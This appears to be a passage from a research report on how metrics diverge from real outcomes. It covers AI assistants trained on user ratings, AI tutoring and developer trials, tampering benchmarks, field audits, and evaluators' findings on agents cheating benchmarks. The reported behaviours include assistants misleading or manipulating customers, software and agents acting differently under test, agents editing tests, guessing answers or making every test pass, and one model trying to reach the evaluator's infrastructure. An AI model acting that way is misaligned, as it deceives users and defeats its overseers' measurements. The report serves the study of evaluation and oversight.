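With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, so a company watching only the ratings would have seen steady progress. The same happened with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Training on immediate shopping feedback also hurt performance outside the task. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on general questions in HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, fell from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, it was 58%.

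Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half of the participants interacted with a model trained on immediate feedback and half with a model trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

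| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings did not differ detectably between the two models. With about 100 people per model, the gap of 0.05 points is a third of its standard error. Even if the gap is real, a company would need roughly 6,200 ratings of each model for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the result would favour the model that misled its customers. After the outcome, the gap was 1.06 points in the other direction, more than five standard errors. These standard errors treat the participants as independent, although they saw only ten scenarios, with answers that the models had generated in advance. The uncertainty about how the two models would compare on other products is therefore larger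 than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Whether simulated outcomes are enough

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight works even if the assistant's own world model simulates the outcomes. That model may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. The training results support this, since true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when this less accurate model supplied the outcomes.

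However, the simulation only had to establish whether a chosen product had a particular feature, which is easy. A company that simulates whether a router fault will return needs a model that can predict router faults. If the model wrongly predicts that restarting a router usually cures the fault, the simulated customers will be happy and training will favour restarts. Keeping the simulator away from the conversation removes the incentive to deceive the rater, but it does not correct the model's errors about which repairs work.

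The assistant also must not be able to influence the simulator. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They also collected the customers' comparisons before training, so the assistant could not learn to influence the simulator. By contrast, the model in *MONA*'s loan experiment could plant hints for the model whose decisions set its reward.

The participants did not experience real outcomes either. Nobody took home a television, and the researchers had given them the requirement. The second rating was better informed but still an opinion. Of the measures, only true utility came from a source that neither the assistant nor the participant could influence.

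Hindsight about a chosen product does not expose false statements about the alternatives, as a failure reported by Liang and colleagues shows. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight presented the $950 machine as the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. That customer would find adjustable racks on delivery and see no reason to complain, but the true utility is 770/950, or 0.81, because the $770 machine also met the requirement. In a variant of the training, raters saw full information about every option, which a real customer seldom gets.

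### Users who are easier to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible to it. Liang and colleagues cite the paper in their later work on hindsight simulation.

Selective manipulation is hard to see in an average. Suppose the invented support agent gives false assurances only to the 3% of customers most likely to believe them, or 300 of the month's 10,000. Even if all 300 would otherwise have had a lasting fix, the overall rate of lasting fixes would fall by only three points, less than the 4.7-point margin of error in an audit of 400 cases. The audit would include only about 12 of these customers. A company with some idea of who is susceptible, such as people who have never set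 up a router, could audit that group at a higher rate and compare its ratings with its lasting fixes.

Hindsight simulation should weaken the incentive for this kind of manipulation, because a user who believed a false assurance would see that it was false before rating the response. But the simulation would have to represent the susceptible users, and Liang and colleagues leave differences in users' preferences and expertise to future work. A later section discusses OpenAI's sycophancy episode of 2025, in which the problem with immediate user approval arose in ordinary use.

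### Practice scores and exam scores

In the experiments on ratings, training an AI on the immediate measure made that measure diverge from the outcome. The two can also diverge without such training. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a test of AI tutors on nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in late 2023 and early 2024. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

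The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions during practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected.

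| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Each AI group's score is the average for students with books alone plus the estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. A school that chose by practice scores would adopt either tool, while one that chose by exam scores would reject GPT Base and see no benefit from GPT Tutor. The estimated drop in exam scores from GPT Base is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10 percentage points, or 3% to 30% of the average exam score.

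The most likely explanation is that students copied GPT Base's answers. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that its reasoning errors lowered scores on the matching exam problems, as they should have if students had studied the faulty solutions. Arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although students should have caught arithmetic errors more easily. To the extent that students copied, their practice scores measured GPT-4's ability in mathematics.

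The students' own judgments were no better a guide to their learning than the practice scores. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they had not. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been misleading about both tools.

The exam came only minutes after the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about the value of delaying a measurement. The exam was informative because the AI could no longer help produce the score. It was a separate measure more than a delayed one, and it took up part of a lesson.

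Not all later trials have found harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI, then took tests without AI immediately and a week later. Access to AI raised scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The two groups may differ in other ways, which could explain part of that contrast. But an immediate test alone, even one without AI, would not have shown that some of the gains were temporary.

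The British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) stopped at early measures. Human tutors supervised an AI tutor called LearnLM on a mathematics platform and approved the vast majority of its draft messages without changes. These approvals show that the messages looked sound to an expert. To find out whether students learned anything lasting, the researchers recommend following them for several months and using external, standardised tests.

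### Developers' estimates and recorded times

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, as restated in METR (2026). *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) points out that the developers believed AI had sped them up. METR (2025) considered presenting this gap between expectation and measurement as the main result, without focusing on whether AI had slowed the developers down.

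A developer who estimates the time saved has to imagine doing the same task without AI. In the trial, the developers only had to record how long each task took, because random assignment provided the comparison. The separate measure therefore still relied on the developers' own records, but recording time is easier than estimating time saved. Time is also only part of the outcome. In METR's second study, some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI.

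The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up. METR still thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

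The study became difficult to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

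Missing tasks can change the estimate considerably. As an invented example, suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 50% on tasks they hold back, and that the held-back tasks would take up a fifth of all working time without AI. The overall saving is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%, more than three times the 4% measured in the experiment. METR thinks its own estimate is probably too low for this reason.

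A company that audits an agent can avoid this gap by sampling from a complete list of finished cases. But to learn how people would have managed without the agent, the company needs some people to work without it, which is becoming harder to arrange. METR's options include shorter experiments with higher pay and a return to fixed tasks that every participant has to do.

### When several measures fail together

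Adding more measures of the same outcome is not necessarily safer than finding one separate measure, because all of them can be wrong at once. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four sets of examples in which this can happen. The first consists of short computer programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a "robber" and a "protector" then change its contents. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed description mentions one. In one example, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock satisfies the second check, and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two so that they pass too.

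Roger and colleagues call a case a *fake positive* when every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad. In the harder part of their training data, 10% of cases are fake positives and 40% are real positives, so one in five cases with all three measurements positive is fake. In another 35%, all three are negative, and in the remaining 15%, one or two are positive, split equally among the six possible combinations. If the diamond is missing in all but the real positives, each measurement is wrong in about 29% of the cases without a diamond. If these errors were independent, all three measurements would be wrong together in about 2.5% of those cases, but they are wrong together in 17%.

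Roger and colleagues chose these proportions, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often agents tamper. They do show how the majority check from an earlier section fails when errors share a cause. For example, one convincing false assurance from the support agent can lead to a closed ticket, no further complaint from the customer and a five-star rating.

The other sets of examples are closer to practical work. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target, then predicted what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI system plans to fake the evidence. Another set contains computer functions with their tests. A function that should add two numbers but only doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The tests miss the error because each adds a number to itself,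 not because anyone altered a record.

The benchmark tests whether a detector can separate real from fake positives without access to the true answers for the difficult cases. One method trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests interference. It then looks for the same signs in cases where all the measurements agree. This method performed best on the stories, though it was far from perfect. On the computer functions, every method performed much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers.

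On the stories, a classifier trained on true answers was almost perfect. Roger and colleagues excluded such answers because they were concerned with future AI systems whose actions people could not understand well enough to check. A company that can send someone to test a customer's line can get true answers, and it can use a random audit to estimate how often all its indicators fail together.

Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into their examples by hand or had GPT-4 generate it, so they tested detection without training any agent to tamper.

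### From an experimental gap to a rate in deployment

These experiments can show that two measures diverge, and by how much under the conditions the researchers chose. The size of the gap may depend on those conditions as much as on the AI. For example, a shopping assistant might always claim that the cheapest product has whatever feature the customer wants. If every customer believes it, some suitable product is always available, and a share m of the cheapest products really has the feature, the average true utility on Liang and colleagues' scale is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1. An honest assistant that recommends the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

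In a shop where m is 30%, the dishonest assistant scores −0.4, and where m is 95% it scores 0.9. Its behaviour and immediate ratings are the same in both shops, but the loss to customers is 14 times as large in the first. An experimenter studying false claims has good reason to build the first shop, because the second would need far more participants to show any effect.

A company therefore can't take a regret rate of 64%, or a 17% fall in exam scores, as a forecast for its own agent. Its customers may check claims elsewhere, its products may nearly all be suitable, or its agent may have learned to raise the metric in a way that no experimenter thought of. The company has to measure both the metric and the outcome on a random sample of the agent's actual work to find out how often they disagree.

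## Field evidence from audits and targets applied to people and firms

Governments judged builders, factories, schools and training centres by metrics long before companies judged AI agents that way. In a few of these cases, researchers also measured the outcome separately, so they could see how far the metric had diverged from the outcome in ordinary work and whether checking reduced the gap.

### Hidden measurements of Indonesian roads

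*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known trial of audits. The trial covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a grant of about $8,800. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The team could steal by reporting more rocks than it had bought, or by claiming wages for neighbours who had worked unpaid.

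The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Olken assigned whole subdistricts to this treatment because officials might expect auditors visiting a neighboring village to visit theirs too.

He measured the effect with his own survey instead of relying on the auditors. After the villages had finished their roads, his engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road and measured the layers. Other surveyors collected prices from sources outside the village and asked workers what the project had paid them. Nobody told the villagers about this survey until the surveyors arrived, and the government's auditors did not receive its results. The survey was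 therefore a held-out audit of the villages' accounts, separate from the government audit that served as the threat.

An independent measurement can still be wrong. Some sand blows off the truck and some gravel sinks between the rocks, so a road seems to contain less than the village bought even when nobody stole anything. Olken's team built four short test roads, measured every delivery and then applied the survey method to the finished surface. The team had used 1.75 times as much gravel as the engineers then found. Without a correction for this, a village with no theft would have seemed to be missing more than two-fifths of its gravel. The estimated level of theft still depends on these corrections, but the comparison between audited and unaudited villages depends on them much less.

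In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it, a fall of 8.5 percentage points. The evidence for this fall is good but not overwhelming. One version of the analysis gives a fall of only 4.8 points, which chance could explain, although it effectively discards about a quarter of the groups within which Olken randomised. When he included smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the fall was about nine points in every version, and statistically significant.

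The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered. In some villages the auditors came during construction and again afterwards. In the others they came only after the engineers had finished measuring. The effect did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because the audits rarely proved theft. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was mostly poor paperwork. In 38% of villages, for example, the team had not followed the rules for inviting bids. The chance of punishment, which the deterrence condition in an earlier section depends on, therefore stayed well below 100%. Elections seem to have added to the threat. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share to about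 6%.

The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the projects might achieve most of the benefit for much less money, but he did not test intermediate rates.

### Where the gaming moved

Even in villages not threatened with an audit, the prices in the accounts were almost exactly right. All the missing money came from overstated quantities, so an auditor who checked only prices would have passed nearly every village. Quantities are harder to check because few people can tell how much sand lies under a road, whereas anyone can ask a dealer what it costs.

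The threat of an audit also changed who got paid work on the road. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not whether workers were related to the people in charge. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have this work, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These increases are large compared with the average of 30% of households that had such work.

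Olken considers it less likely that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, since people with many other social ties in the village did not gain jobs in the same way, and officials' relatives more often held the better-paid jobs. He calls the evidence suggestive. Whatever the officials' motive, a company that audits only whether its support agent's repairs last should also watch what the audit doesn't cover, such as how many refunds the agent gives.

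Olken also tested whether the road's users could do the monitoring. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. However, the invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their pay, while the whole village would have shared the benefit of more gravel.

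Other villages received anonymous comment forms as well as invitations. In these villages, 17.9% of road spending was missing where schoolchildren took the forms home and 27.8% where neighbourhood heads handed them out. The second figure is slightly higher than in villages with neither forms nor invitations. Yet the comments were more favourable where the heads chose who received a form. The heads seem to have given the forms to people who already liked the project, though they did not alter any answers. A support agent might similarly ask for a rating only when a customer sounds pleased.

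The villagers' general impressions were not a good substitute either. Their views about corruption in the project were related to inflated prices, which were rare, but essentially unrelated to missing quantities, which was where the money was going.

### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

In Indonesia, the auditors worked for the government, but in many markets the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to change this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a pollution audit every year.

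Their trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. Plants under that system paid around 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although taking all the required measurements typically cost more. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all of them. The other half entered a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
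2. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

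Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors did not know these checks might happen, and nobody used the results to reward or punish them. The auditors had reported particulate matter, a common air pollutant, above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while the colleges found it above the limit at 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

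Some of this difference could have arisen without false reporting, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. But this would not explain why so many readings were just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were also 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, which points to false reporting.

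Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported a share of legal readings 29 percentage points higher than the backchecks found. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of particulate matter readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They offer some weaker evidence.

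| Part of the package | Evidence about its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment and payment from a central fund | None, although the researchers argue that neither would work well alone |
| Backchecks | Tentative: under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate |
| Bonus for accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, while reports under the old system stayed flat |
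| Higher pay | Extra income alone is an unlikely cause, because firms in both systems still reported less truthfully under the old one |

The evidence on the bonus compares two years rather than randomly chosen groups, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

More accurate reports are only useful if they lead to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had independent teams measure emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

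The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but many still exceeded the limits, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator sent a closure warning or ordered a plant's electricity cut off in response to fewer than 10% of readings that were over the limit but less than 1.5 times it, compared with more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit.

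A company that counted only legal readings would therefore have missed most of the improvement. It would also have missed some by looking only at plants that submitted an audit. Each year, around 30% of plants submitted none, and the effect was smaller and statistically insignificant among those that did. Duflo and colleagues think that, under the old system, especially dirty plants avoided submitting reports. Their final survey included such plants because it drew on the full list. An audit of a support agent should likewise include the conversations the agent hands over.

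The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers found other evidence that those readings were genuine. They and Olken warn that their trials were short. Auditors and the people who check them may learn to collude over time, and Olken suggests rotating auditors to make this harder.

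### School tests with and without consequences

American schools offer a much larger comparison, though without random assignment. Many states reward or penalise schools and teachers according to pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government gives a separate test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), to a random sample of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of its questions, and neither pupils nor schools receive a score. Teachers have little reason to prepare their classes for NAEP and little idea which questions their pupils will get.

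If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on both the state test and NAEP, but the gain should be smaller on NAEP if they have mostly learned the state test's recurring features, such as the types of question it often uses. Researchers call the part of a gain that does not carry over *score inflation*.

Texas became the best-known case in the 1990s, when scores on its state test rose quickly. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with the state's results on NAEP, a separate national test. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils had improved significantly more than pupils nationally, but by less than the state test suggested. The NAEP results confirmed that some of the improvement was real but cast doubt on its size.

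The paper came out two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate, and it seemed to contradict another RAND study. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict. The earlier study had praised Texas for its NAEP gains, while Klein and colleagues found those gains small and mostly similar to the nation's. Both groups treated NAEP as the better evidence but disagreed about how well Texas had done on it. The answer depends on the years, subjects and pupils compared, so researchers can disagree about results even when nobody games the test.

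The gap was wider in Kentucky. Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, and Sheila Barron reported in 1998 that gains on the state's own mathematics test were roughly four times as large as those on NAEP. Part of such a gap may reflect real learning, because a state test follows the state's curriculum more closely. If Kentucky's teachers spent more time on state priorities that NAEP hardly covered, NAEP would understate what pupils had learned.

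An earlier study by Koretz and others avoided much of this problem by comparing two similar commercial tests. When a large school district replaced one with the other, third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, but they recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, which scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district still used it. The recovery had come mainly from growing familiarity with the new test.

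A company's stored test cases become less useful in a similar way. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has stayed useful longer because no single school gains anything by preparing for it.

### Job training judged too early

The US Job Training Partnership Act, which ran from the early 1980s until the end of the 1990s, paid local centres to train unemployed and poor people. Centres that met targets for trainees' employment and wages earned bonuses. The programme aimed to raise long-run earnings, but it recorded outcomes when trainees left or within a few months. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith explain that following people for years is expensive and gives managers no quick feedback.

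Those early figures were also weak because the programme did not estimate how the same people would have done without training. In an invented example, one centre takes people of whom 80% would have found work anyway and raises this to 82%, while another takes people with a 30% chance and raises it to 50%. The second centre has a much lower employment rate but ten times the effect. Barnow and Smith write that an ideal scheme would reward the effect on earnings and service to people who are hard to help. A scheme could easily count such people, but it would need a comparison group to measure the effect.

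A national evaluation of this programme had randomly admitted some applicants and turned others away, which provided a comparison group. Using its data, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the early measures were only weakly related to long-run effects, and that higher early scores sometimes went with smaller gains. This can happen if, for instance, good training leads people to continue their education. They then earn little at first and more later, so their early earnings make successful training look like a failure.

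These measures were poor surrogates, in the sense defined earlier, even without gaming. Waiting longer would have captured the gains from further education, but only a comparison group would have corrected the misleading comparison between the two invented centres.

Heckman and colleagues also looked for *cream skimming*, the practice of enrolling people who will do well anyway, which many critics of performance targets had feared. They found that centres responded to the targets, but that cream skimming neither raised nor lowered the programme's efficiency much.

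Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, economists who studied the programme's incentives, found that one way managers responded was by choosing when to count a trainee as having left. The programme recorded whether trainees had a job on their official leaving date, which a centre could set up to 90 days after training ended. A manager could therefore immediately record the departure of a trainee who had a job, and keep an unemployed one enrolled in case they found work.

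Suppose that 50 of 100 trainees have jobs on the day training ends. Over the next 90 days, another 20 find lasting jobs and 10 of the original 50 lose theirs. The employment rate is 50% when training ends and 60% 90 days later, but a manager who picks the best date for each trainee can report 70%. The extra ten points don't benefit any trainee. Courty and Marschke found that real gaming of this kind did harm, because it was associated with smaller benefits from training.

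A later measure helps only if someone other than the measured party sets its date. For the support agent, the 30 days should run from a time stamp that the agent can't change, and should not restart if the agent reopens the case. The chapter *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* adds that officials learn a measure's weaknesses through daily experience, so designers have to keep revising it.

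### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a test can fail even when its instruments are accurate and nobody alters the results. US regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the cars' software recognised this test from signs such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road.

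Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in a California laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator ran further tests and still found high emissions, and the company eventually admitted what it had done.

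In this report's terms, the software gamed the metric without tampering with it. The laboratory correctly recorded the cars' emissions. Testing ten times as many cars on the same rollers would not have exposed the gaming, because those cars would have passed too.

The road tests, by contrast, needed only two cars to raise the alarm, because the same kind of software ran in about 480,000 cars in the United States. Olken had to measure hundreds of roads because each village made its own decisions. An AI agent is more like the cars, since every copy of a version has the same weights. A few well-chosen checks may reveal that a version behaves differently under test, but estimating how often it fails customers still requires a random sample.

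### What carries over to AI agents

The trials in Indonesia and Gujarat each combined a threat with a measurement, and only the measurement is easy to apply to AI agents. The engineers' holes in the road, the surprise readings at plants under the old system, NAEP and the portable instruments all gave useful results even though the people they measured had not been threatened with them. These measurements worked because people could not prepare for them or change the results. The same should hold for an agent that can't tell which cases are in the sample and can't access the records.

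This may or may not be easier to arrange for software. A company can control which files an agent reads, but not what village officials hear from their neighbours. However, an agent that handles thousands of cases may come across traces of an audit that no official would have seen.

Theft fell on Java because officials had a stake in the future. They expected to go on living in the village, and some wanted to be re-elected. In Gujarat, the auditors had future income to lose, and the dirtiest plants feared closure. A deployed model with fixed weights has no comparable stake. The 8.5-point fall in theft is therefore evidence about how a vendor's managers might react to a contract with audits and penalties, but it doesn't predict how their model would react.

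The findings on auditor independence also apply to the vendor's managers. A language model that grades another model's work can't take a bribe, but a vendor that chooses the grader can try several and keep the most lenient. The remedies from Gujarat fit this case well. The customer, or someone acting for it, can assign the grader, pay for it from the customer's budget and have people regrade a random share of the work.

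The results on lag also differ in whether they depend on incentives. Managers chose their trainees' leaving dates because bonuses depended on them, and an agent would do something similar only if training or selection had rewarded it. But early employment was only weakly related to long-run earnings, so it would have misled the government even if every manager had ignored the bonuses. In the same way, a one-day resolution rate can mislead a company about an honest agent.

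It is harder to say whether auditing AI agents would also shift gaming elsewhere, as happened with the extra jobs for relatives. That shift requires someone or something to search for alternatives. An agent that no longer learns will not start giving away refunds because auditors have begun to check its repairs. But if the company then trains a new version, or tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one that does best in the audit, that process can act as the search, and it may find what the auditors ignore faster than a village committee would.

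The numbers from these studies don't carry over to AI agents, because how much theft an audit prevents, or how far a test score drifts from what pupils know, depends on local penalties, customs and opportunities. But the most troubling behaviour, acting differently under test, doesn't require fear of punishment. Volkswagen's software did this, though only the company's engineers had careers to protect. An agent could learn to do the same from training in which test cases and real ones look different. A company can check for this by giving the agent staged cases and comparing its rate of lasting fixes with the rate on live cases of the same kind.

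## What evaluators found when agents could reach the scorer

Since late 2025, several organisations that test AI agents have searched detailed records of what the agents did during tests, looking for agents that raised their scores by illegitimate means. Most of the tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks scored by a program. Agents need files, tools and sometimes the internet to do these tasks, and any of these may give them access to the answers or the scorer.

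Evaluators usually call the behaviour *cheating*. The term overlaps with metric gaming but is broader, because some evaluators also count failed attempts, which don't raise the score.

### Rare successes and common attempts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Each log records one model's attempt at one task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two categories. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automated scorer without doing what the task intended, for example by switching off a check that its code was failing.

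| Benchmark | Task | Category | Logs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string in a hacking challenge | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past fault in open-source software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Exploit a known software vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

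The rates behind these averages vary widely between models and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks, for 2,490 logs in total. All five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so the rate for that model was 1%. Both cases of contamination came from o3, another OpenAI model. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. The 4.8% average therefore depends heavily on the design of those tasks, and closing a few loopholes would lower it for every model.

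Reported cheating rates also depend on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit from April 2026 that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. CAISI's figure for the same benchmark was 0.3%, but CAISI divided by all logs, including failures. If its models had solved 30% of the tasks, 0.3% of all logs would be 1% of the successful ones. The April audit also counted agents that overwrote tests, whereas CAISI's Cybench figure covers only answers found online.

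Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the test files on at least one task. They gained nothing because the scoring system restores the original files before grading, a simple precaution that puts part of the measurement out of the agent's reach.

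Other safeguards may not be enough if the agent can still interfere with the program that runs the tests. *Every Model Cheats* describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass.

Test answers can also end up in the agent's instructions. In an August 2026 test, some models asked to improve a prompt copied test cases into it. Suppose the support company has a model rewrite its agent's instructions and scores the result on 50 stored complaints. If the new instructions contain the right answers to 20 complaints that the old version got wrong, the score rises by 40 percentage points without any benefit to new customers. Repeated use of a test set gradually reveals its contents, as an earlier section described, but a model that can read the cases can copy the answers on its first try. The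 company should score the new instructions on cases that the model rewriting them has never seen.

CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so three language models reviewed each one (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models received a list of known forms of cheating, with examples, and information about the intended solution. Each gave its findings a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported those that averaged at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

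The human check removes false alarms but does not find cases the reviewers missed, so CAISI treats its rates as lower bounds. To estimate the misses, people would have to read a random sample of the logs the reviewers passed. If they read about 1,000 and found no cheating, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewers had missed cheating in fewer than 0.3% of all the passed logs, which is the combined rate CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified.

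### What a transcript can establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar analysis of its cybersecurity evaluations, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. The evaluations ask a model to find a secret string in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. The analysis counts an action as cheating if it serves as a shortcut to the goal and is either out of scope or against the rules. An action can count as cheating without any intent to deceive.

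The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat in some runs, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not attempt it more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases. In one run, a setup error by AISI made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, to the point of attempting to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert.

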